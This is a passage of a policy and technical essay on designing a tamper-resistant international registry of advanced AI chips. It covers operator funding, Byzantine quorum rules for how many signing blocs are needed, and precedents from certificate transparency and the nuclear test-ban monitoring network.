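Buyers would barely notice the $2 fee. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and of one of Google's cheaper TPUs at about $2,700, so the fee would add less than 0.1 per cent to either. Even if inspections made the registry ten times as expensive, the fee would add less than 0.1 per cent to the price of an H100.

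If each operator kept the fees for its own entries, an operator that asked sellers awkward questions might lose their business to one that did not. A central fund that paid every operator the same amount would remove the incentive to avoid such questions, but all the operators would then depend on the fund, which would itself depend on a few American chip makers. A bad year for chip sales would reduce the fund's income, but the operators would still have to maintain the old records.

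Dues suit work that benefits all members, such as inspections, and a poor state could pay less than a rich one. But members could withhold dues for political reasons. If the United States disliked an inspector's report on its data centres, it could withhold $8.8 million without leaving the treaty or admitting why.

If host states pay, each operator has a different funder, and most governments could afford $2.5 million a year. However, a government that can already give its operator orders could then also threaten to cut the operator's budget, which would be easier to do quietly than getting a court order. The operator would have little reason to complain in public.

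An endowment would protect an operator from this kind of pressure if the host government could not reach the capital. The logs alone would need five endowments of $62.5 million each, or $312.5 million in total. That is less than 2 per cent of the $19.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates buyers spent on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024. The money might still be hard to raise, because governments usually budget by the year and dislike giving up control of money.

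It is probably best to fund the logs from an endowment and inspections from dues or fees. A shortfall in dues or fees could then reduce inspections without stopping anyone from recording a sale. The reverse arrangement would be much worse, because a shortfall could interrupt the logs, and sales that went unrecorded during the gap would be hard to reconstruct.

### Operators that share a funder

Separate operators need separate funders for the same reason that they need separate servers. Suppose a registry has five operators, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they leave independently of each other, the chance that three or more leave in the same year is:

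```
exactly three:  10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²  =  0.0081
exactly four:    5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9   =  0.00045
all five:            0.1⁵         =  0.00001
total                             =  0.00856, or about 0.9%
```

Now suppose that three of the five operators share a funder that has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing each year, and that all three would leave if it did but not otherwise. At most two operators can leave while the funder stays, so the chance of losing three or more in a year is exactly 10 per cent. That is almost twelve times as high as when all five leave independently, although each operator is as likely to leave as before and the registry still loses one every two years on average.

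| Who pays | Chance of losing three or more in a year |
|---|---|
| Five separate funders | 0.9% |
| Two operators share a funder | 2.8% |
| Three operators share a funder | 10% |

Suppose the registry replaced departing operators by the start of the next year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one year with three or more departures would be 8 per cent if each operator had its own funder and 65 per cent if three shared one. After such a year, at most two operators would remain. If the registry required two receipts for each entry, either operator could then stop all new entries by closing or by refusing them.

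Shared funders are not always obvious. While Sectigo sponsored Oak, a log run by Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that collected one receipt from Oak and one from Sectigo's own log was using two separate operators, but Sectigo was paying for both logs. The sponsorship made sense because the web was short of large logs and Oak might not have opened without it. A chip registry could accept similar sponsorship to get a new operator started, but set a date by which the operator had to find its own funding.

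Funders can also depend on the same source of income. Five foundations might each support a different operator but all invest their money in the shares of American technology companies. If those shares collapsed, chip sales would probably fall too, so any fees the registry relied on to make up the loss would shrink at the same time. The registry's founders would have to ask each operator where its funder gets its money and what would happen to that income in a slump.

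### How an operator should leave

Let's Encrypt closed Oak in an orderly way. Aas announced when Oak would stop taking new entries and when it would be switched off. He then changed the dates so that browsers would fully trust the new logs before Oak stopped taking entries. Other authorities had time to switch, and Let's Encrypt remained an operator throughout. Valsorda advises anyone who opens a log to plan on staying for at least three years.

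An operator that leaves permanently has to give longer notice, because someone must replace it. Chrome's team expected to need about 100 days to monitor and roll out a new shard from DigiCert, an operator it already knew. A new chip log operator would also have to hire staff, pass a security audit and satisfy several governments, so a year's notice seems a reasonable minimum.

Requiring notice does not guarantee funding during the notice period, because a funder that has decided to leave has little reason to pay for its final year. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it had met its financial obligations for that year. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues unpaid by the organisation's count.

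The operator therefore needs to build up a reserve while its funder still supports it. Under the invented budget, $5 million would keep one log running for two years, which allows a year of notice and a year for the successor to settle in. AFRINIC had plenty of cash when the court froze its accounts, so the reserve should be held in a different bank and a different country from the operating funds. Someone other than the departing funder would also have to control the reserve.

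The successor should be named in advance. It would open a new log with its own key, because if the old operator handed over its key, either organisation could sign in the other's name. The old operator would close its log as it would close a shard, and the successor would carry the holdings forward from the last tree head. It would be better to prepare a new organisation for this role, because the registry would have one fewer operator if one of the other four took over.

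A successor also needs the log's entries. A departing state might forbid its operator to send them abroad, as China could under its data laws, so the successor would need a copy from the start, updated daily. This means one more organisation could leak the complete record. To reduce that risk, the copy could be encrypted and the key divided among several other members, who would release it only if the operator left or stopped responding. The successor could then take over even if a government ordered its operator to shut down overnight, although any entries made since the last update would be lost.

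## How many operators, in how many blocs

The number of blocs in a registry matters more than the number of operators. A bloc is a set of operators that one government or alliance could direct or disable at the same time. Even if a registry has many separately funded operators, very few governments may have authority over them.

The number of operators needed is easiest to work out if they all share one log. Each operator signs the log's tree heads, and customs officers and inspectors accept a tree head and the entries it covers only if enough operators have signed it. A quorum is any set of operators large enough to meet this requirement. If the operators kept separate logs, they could countersign each other's tree heads as witnesses do, and the same numbers would apply.

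### Why two blocs are not enough

The signing rule has two aims:

- No bloc can get a false record accepted alone.
- No bloc can stop true records by refusing to sign.

A false record here means one that honest operators would refuse to sign, such as a sale by a dealer who no longer holds the chips. Honest operators might still sign a record of a sale to a front company, because nothing in the entry shows that the buyer is a front.

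Suppose every operator belongs to either an American or a Chinese bloc. To meet the second aim, true records must be accepted even if all the American operators refuse to sign, so the Chinese signatures must be enough on their own. But then China can also forge a record without American signatures. The same argument works with the countries reversed.

A registry with operators in two blocs cannot prevent both vetoes and forgery by a single bloc. Requiring signatures from both blocs gives each a veto, while requiring signatures from only one lets either bloc forge the log alone. Adding operators to each bloc does not help, because the same tradeoff applies with fifty American and fifty Chinese operators. The registry also cannot waive a bloc's signature only when its operators are offline, because a customs office cannot tell a broken connection from a refusal to sign.

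A third bloc solves this problem if signatures from any two of the three are enough. No bloc can then forge the log alone, and if one refuses to sign, the other two can keep the log running.

### Two conflicting tree heads

With three blocs, A, B and C, a different deception is still possible. Suppose a dealer in C sells the same 1,000 chips twice, to a firm in A and to a firm in B, and C's operator helps with the fraud. C's operator signs one tree head that includes the sale to A's firm, and A's operator signs it too. C's operator then signs a conflicting tree head that includes the sale to B's firm, and B's operator signs that one.

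A and B have each honestly signed one tree head. Each tree head has the two signatures it needs, so the same chips have two recorded holders. If A and B later compare tree heads, C's signatures will prove that C lied, but customs may already have acted on both versions.

With a fourth bloc, D, the registry can require signatures from any three. C then needs two partners for each version:

```
tree head 1:   A   B   C
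tree head 2:   B   C   D        in both: B and C
```

Any two groups of three blocs chosen from four share at least two blocs. If only C is dishonest, two conflicting tree heads cannot both get three signatures, because at least one honest bloc would have to sign both, and an honest operator never does. C also cannot forge a tree head alone, because that takes three signatures, or block one alone, because the other three blocs can supply them.

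The operators also need a procedure for agreeing on a tree head. If two honest operators signed one version and two signed another, neither version would have the three signatures it needs, and the log would stop. Procedures called Byzantine agreement protocols let the operators try again without approving both versions.

### The general condition

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out when such arrangements are possible for data copied across several servers. "Byzantine" means that a faulty server may do anything, including lie. The paper assumes that the designer knows which sets of servers might fail together. The designer only needs to list the largest of these sets, which *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) calls fail-prone sets. In a chip registry, the fail-prone sets would be the blocs.

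One version of Malkhi and Reiter's result covers "self-verifying" data, which carry a signature so that a faulty server cannot alter them unnoticed. Their example is a database of public-key certificates, where a faulty server could still hide that a key had been revoked. Chip entries signed by buyer and seller would be similar. If a chip's March buyer resold it in June, an operator could not rewrite the June entry unnoticed, but it could hide the entry so that the March buyer still looked like the current holder.

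For data of this kind, any two quorums must share at least one operator outside whichever bloc is lying, and for every bloc there must be a quorum with none of its members. Both requirements can be met exactly when no three blocs together include every operator (Malkhi and Reiter).

Three blocs are too few. Suppose every operator belongs to bloc A, B or C. For the log to keep running when A refuses to sign, operators in B and C must be able to form a quorum without A. Operators in A and C must also be able to form one without B, in case B refuses. Only operators in C can be in both quorums, so if C lies and signs two conflicting tree heads, each can get a quorum.

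Suppose that no three blocs together include every operator. The registry can then let all the operators outside any one bloc form a quorum. The quorum without bloc A and the quorum without bloc B share every operator outside those two blocs. Whichever third bloc is lying, at least one of the shared operators is outside it, because otherwise the three blocs would include every operator.

The simple case has n operators, any f of which might fail together. Let q be the number of signatures required. The operators that still work must be able to form a quorum, so q can be at most n − f. Two groups of q operators share at least 2q − n members, and this number must be larger than f. Putting these together gives:

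```
2q > n + f    and    q ≤ n − f
n + f  <  2q  ≤  2n − 2f
n > 3f
```

To tolerate one dishonest operator, the registry needs at least four operators in total. If up to f of its n operators may be dishonest, the smallest safe quorum is (n + f + 1) / 2 signatures, rounded up, or three out of four. Larger registries need not require every signature they can expect to get, as *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) points out. With ten independent operators, one of them dishonest, six signatures are enough, although nine would normally be available.

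The next table lists how many blocs would have to act together to cause each kind of harm, with each bloc counted as one signature.

| Blocs | Signatures required | To forge | To block | To support two conflicting tree heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Four is the smallest number with no 1 in its row. To withstand any two blocs acting together, the registry needs seven.

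Unsigned entries would raise the minimum number of blocs from four to five. If customs officers asked the operators who held a chip, and the answers carried no signature from the buyer or seller, Malkhi and Reiter's stricter condition for ordinary data would apply. It requires that no four blocs together include every operator. If even a fourth bloc is hard to find, that is a good reason to require buyers and sellers to sign.

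Blocs can also overlap. If a registry has one operator each in the United States, China, India and Brazil, and the Indian operator rents its servers from an American cloud company, that operator belongs to the American bloc as well as its own. The American, Chinese and Brazilian blocs together then include all four operators, so the condition fails.

Malkhi and Reiter also count identical software as a reason servers might fail together. If the four operators used only two programs between them, someone who had hidden a back door in both programs could control all four operators. Most software faults are less serious, but the condition has to cover the worst case.

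### When ten operators are too few

A registry can appear to pass the test because its designers counted operators instead of blocs. Suppose it has ten operators, six of them in one alliance, and requires seven signatures. Seven signatures is the correct quorum if at most three operators could fail together, since 10 is more than 3 × 3, but the six operators in the alliance could all fail together.

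The alliance has only six signatures, so it cannot forge alone. It can block, because the other four operators cannot supply seven signatures. It can also sign two conflicting tree heads and get a different outsider to add the seventh signature to each. Both outsiders would be acting honestly, since each would have seen only one version.

Changing the number of signatures does not solve the problem:

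| Signatures required | Can the alliance forge alone? | Can it block? | Can it support two conflicting tree heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 or 10 | No | Yes | No |

The remedy is to count each bloc once, as Malkhi and Reiter do with clusters of servers. If the four outsiders belong to three other blocs, the registry has four blocs and can require signatures from three of them. The alliance's six operators then count for no more than a bloc with a single operator. The alliance would probably object, especially if it was paying for six of the ten operators.

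The registry also needs a rule for when a bloc counts as having signed a tree head. If one signature were enough, an honest bloc could accidentally support two conflicting tree heads if two of its operators saw different versions. Requiring signatures from more than half of the bloc's operators prevents this, since any two majorities have an operator in common.

Extra operators within a bloc are still useful against ordinary breakdowns. Suppose each operator is available 99 per cent of the time, as Chrome requires of CT logs, and their outages are independent. If one of four blocs refuses to sign, the other three must all be available:

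```
one operator in each bloc:          0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99     =  97.0%    (out for 260 hours a year)
three in each, two of them sign:    0.9997 × 0.9997 × 0.9997  =  99.9%    (out for 8 hours a year)
```

Two operators in each bloc would be worse than one, because both would have to sign. The practical choice is therefore one operator per bloc or three, for a total of four or twelve. At an invented cost of $2.5 million per operator, that is $10 million or $30 million a year. Four might be enough, since most shipments could wait a few hours for a tree head, and outages would total 260 hours only if a bloc refused to sign for a whole year.

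### Four arrangements

A single treaty body would keep one count of the world's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a reason for wanting a complete count, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Its proposed coalition of states would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The global registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could also have a single operator.

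The body would need staff and servers in some country, and rival states would have to trust it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that a third party trusted by everyone may be hard to find. Among other options, it suggests that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together for sensitive AI computation. A treaty body could keep its log there too, so that the host state could not secretly seize the servers. If the body also split its signing key among several states, those states would in effect be the operators, and the registry would again need four blocs.

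An allied consortium would be easier to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies set up a registry of advanced chips. It could begin with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The most important companies in the supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so few governments would have to agree. Other states would have a reason to join later, because members could refuse to sell chips to those that did not meet agreed safety standards.

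Belfield sees advantages in including China in the international agency that would set those standards, but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. He cites general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the export controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. He concedes that restricting chip sales in this way would encourage smuggling and create a resented divide between states, and could further antagonise China.

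The allies could also start checking entries soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (which enforces American export controls), exporters or accredited auditors could do the checks. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help to monitor international agreements. But a rival state would probably count all three kinds of checker as part of the American bloc.

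Whether this matters depends on the registry's purpose. China does not have to believe the record if the aim is to keep chips out of China. But it would have to believe the American count under a treaty in which it limits its own computing power in return for American limits, and an allied registry gives it little reason to do so.

A pair of logs, one American and one Chinese, would involve only the two states with the most at stake. Each state would keep a full copy of the other's log, and neither would depend on a third country's honesty or competence. If both had to sign every tree head, neither could forge one or present two versions of a log on its own. But either could also stop the other from recording sales by refusing to sign.

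That veto may do limited harm if chips can be used without a valid record. If Washington refused to sign for Chinese sales, it would lose a record it wanted, and Chinese data centres could go on using the chips. The veto becomes dangerous if chips need a valid record to clear customs or run. A pair of logs would therefore suit a treaty based on inspections better than one based on blocking unregistered chips. The logs would also depend on relations between two governments, as did the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

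The fourth arrangement has operators in an American-led bloc, a Chinese bloc and two non-aligned blocs, and requires signatures from three of the four. It is the only arrangement that meets both aims and prevents one bloc from supporting conflicting tree heads. Either Washington or Beijing could record a sale without the other's consent, as long as both non-aligned blocs agreed. The two non-aligned hosts would gain influence over a technology that neither controls.

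The table assumes that the allied consortium has five operators in five countries and requires four signatures.

| Arrangement | One government coerces the operators it can reach | An alliance colludes | The largest funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single treaty body | The host state may be able to forge and block | Members that control the staff can forge and block | Recording stops when reserves run out, unless others pay more |
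| Allied consortium | A smaller ally can do neither; the United States may be able to do both through the others | It can forge and block, since it is the registry | The other allies can probably pay |
| US and Chinese logs, both signing | It can block but not forge | Allies add nothing, but the two states together can deceive everyone else | One signature is missing, so recording stops |
| Four blocs, three signing | It can neither forge nor block | Two blocs can block and support conflicting tree heads, but not forge | The other three can continue if they fund themselves |

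Four blocs do best in the table, but an alliance could stop the registry by winning over one non-aligned host. The signing rule would be public, so everyone would know that the alliance needed only one more bloc.

### Whether four independent blocs exist

The United States and China clearly count as two blocs, but governments would disagree about many of the others. The United States might consider a Japanese operator independent, while China would probably expect Japan to side with the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably count all twelve DNS root server operators as one bloc, since the few non-American ones are in Europe and Japan. The quorum would have to satisfy each state's own list of blocs for every state to trust it.

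India, Brazil, Switzerland and the Gulf states are possible non-aligned hosts, but many such countries need American chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on their supply. Washington could use this dependence to threaten their supply if their operators kept signing for China. SWIFT gave way to similar American pressure over Iranian banks.

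Making a foreign operator stop signing is easier than making it lie, because silence proves nothing against it. The registry could plan for this difference. Let l be the number of operators that one government can make lie, and s the number that it can stop from signing honestly, including the liars. The earlier calculation then becomes:

```
2q > n + l    and    q ≤ n − s
n > 2s + l
```

Suppose that each government can make only its own operator lie, but can silence both its own operator and one foreign operator. Then l is 1 and s is 2, so the registry needs six operators and must require four signatures. If a government could silence two foreign operators, the registry would need eight operators and five signatures.

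This makes it somewhat easier to find hosts, because a country does not have to be immune to American or Chinese pressure as long as its operator would go silent rather than sign a false tree head. But the registry then needs six or eight such countries instead of four, and each additional country that holds the full entries gives another government the ability to read them.

Even independent operators would rely on the same companies for the list of new chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. If TSMC and a chip designer left 10,000 chips off their lists, honest operators in all four blocs could still sign the false total. Adding another operator would not expose the omission, though factory inspections might.

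Neither CT nor the root server system has four blocs that rival governments accept as independent. A registry might be able to create them, for example by paying for hosts' servers so that the hosts do not need American cloud companies. Until it does, it would be safer to assume two or three blocs and plan to detect lies that the signing rule cannot prevent.

### When only detection is possible

Detecting a split view takes fewer blocs than preventing one. *Fortress* (2026) explains that systems such as CT rely on "eventual detection", meaning that honest participants eventually discover any split view. Existing systems do this through gossip or by publishing each new state of the data on a bulletin board that everyone trusts and can read.

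*Fortress* asks whether people's existing contacts could replace the bulletin board. Users of a messaging service have contact lists, and software publishers deal with their users. Chip traders have contacts too, so every shipment could carry the latest tree head the seller had seen. If the buyer had seen a conflicting one, the two signed tree heads would expose the operators.

Export controls would weaken this method between rivals, where it is needed most. American and allied firms sell few advanced chips to China, so shipments would carry few tree heads between the two sides. A government could therefore show its rival a different log from the one its own side sees, and few shipments would carry the tree heads that expose the difference. To prevent this, the rival governments would have to exchange tree heads directly, perhaps every hour.

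One honest rival with its own copy of the log is enough to detect a split view, however many operators have signed it. But detection does not recover the chips, so it matters how often rivals compare tree heads. If two states compared them only once a year, a hidden buyer could use 1,000 chips for up to a year before anyone noticed. Hourly comparison would reduce this to about an hour.

### The test-ban precedent for full copies

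Rival states already share complete monitoring data under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which more than 185 countries have signed but which has not yet entered into force. The treaty's Vienna-based organisation, the CTBTO, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Its network of 337 facilities includes stations that measure ground vibrations, and each host country owns and operates the facilities on its soil, according to CTBTO's *Membership Benefits*.

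The organisation's data centre gives every member state access to all the raw data and all its analyses, free and on equal terms. The data legally belong to the member states. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* says members receive the location, magnitude, time and depth of a suspected test within hours. Many members have national data centres where their own scientists can repeat the analysis. The members, not the organisation, judge whether a state has broken the treaty.

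A chip registry could copy most of this. Host states would run the operators, and every member would receive the full log as it grew. National data centres could rebuild the tree and compare tree heads. A state that distrusted the registry's staff could add up the entries itself instead of relying on their count.

A dispute in February 2026 tested how far shared data can settle an accusation. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He relied on data from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, which had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at China's Lop Nor test site. Yeaw said the signal was inconsistent with an earthquake or mining. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume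 its own tests.

The CTBTO (2026) said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. The network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller. In an earlier statement, the CTBTO (2026) put that threshold at roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

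In the reported exchange, the United States, China and the organisation disagreed about what the station's record meant, but none of them claimed it was false. Full copies of a chip log could narrow disputes in the same way. The two sides would agree that the log listed 1,000 chips at a university, but would need an inspection to settle whether the army was using them. The test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

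Seismic stations have an advantage that log operators lack, because ground vibrations cross borders. A station in Kazakhstan can pick up an event in China whether or not Beijing cooperates, but an operator in India gets no such signal from a sale between two Chinese companies. If nobody submits the sale, every state will hold an identical copy of an incomplete log.

Chip entries are also more sensitive than most seismic records, so states could hold encrypted full copies. Each bloc could hold one share of the key, as the servers do in a scheme by Herlihy and Tygar that Malkhi and Reiter describe. The operators would still have to see a code for each chip to detect when a dealer sold it twice.

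The shares pose the same problem as the signatures. If there are three blocs and any two can open an entry, no bloc can read the log alone, and none can prevent the other two from investigating a suspicious sale. If there are only an American and a Chinese bloc, either each can read every entry on its own, or each can veto the other's requests.
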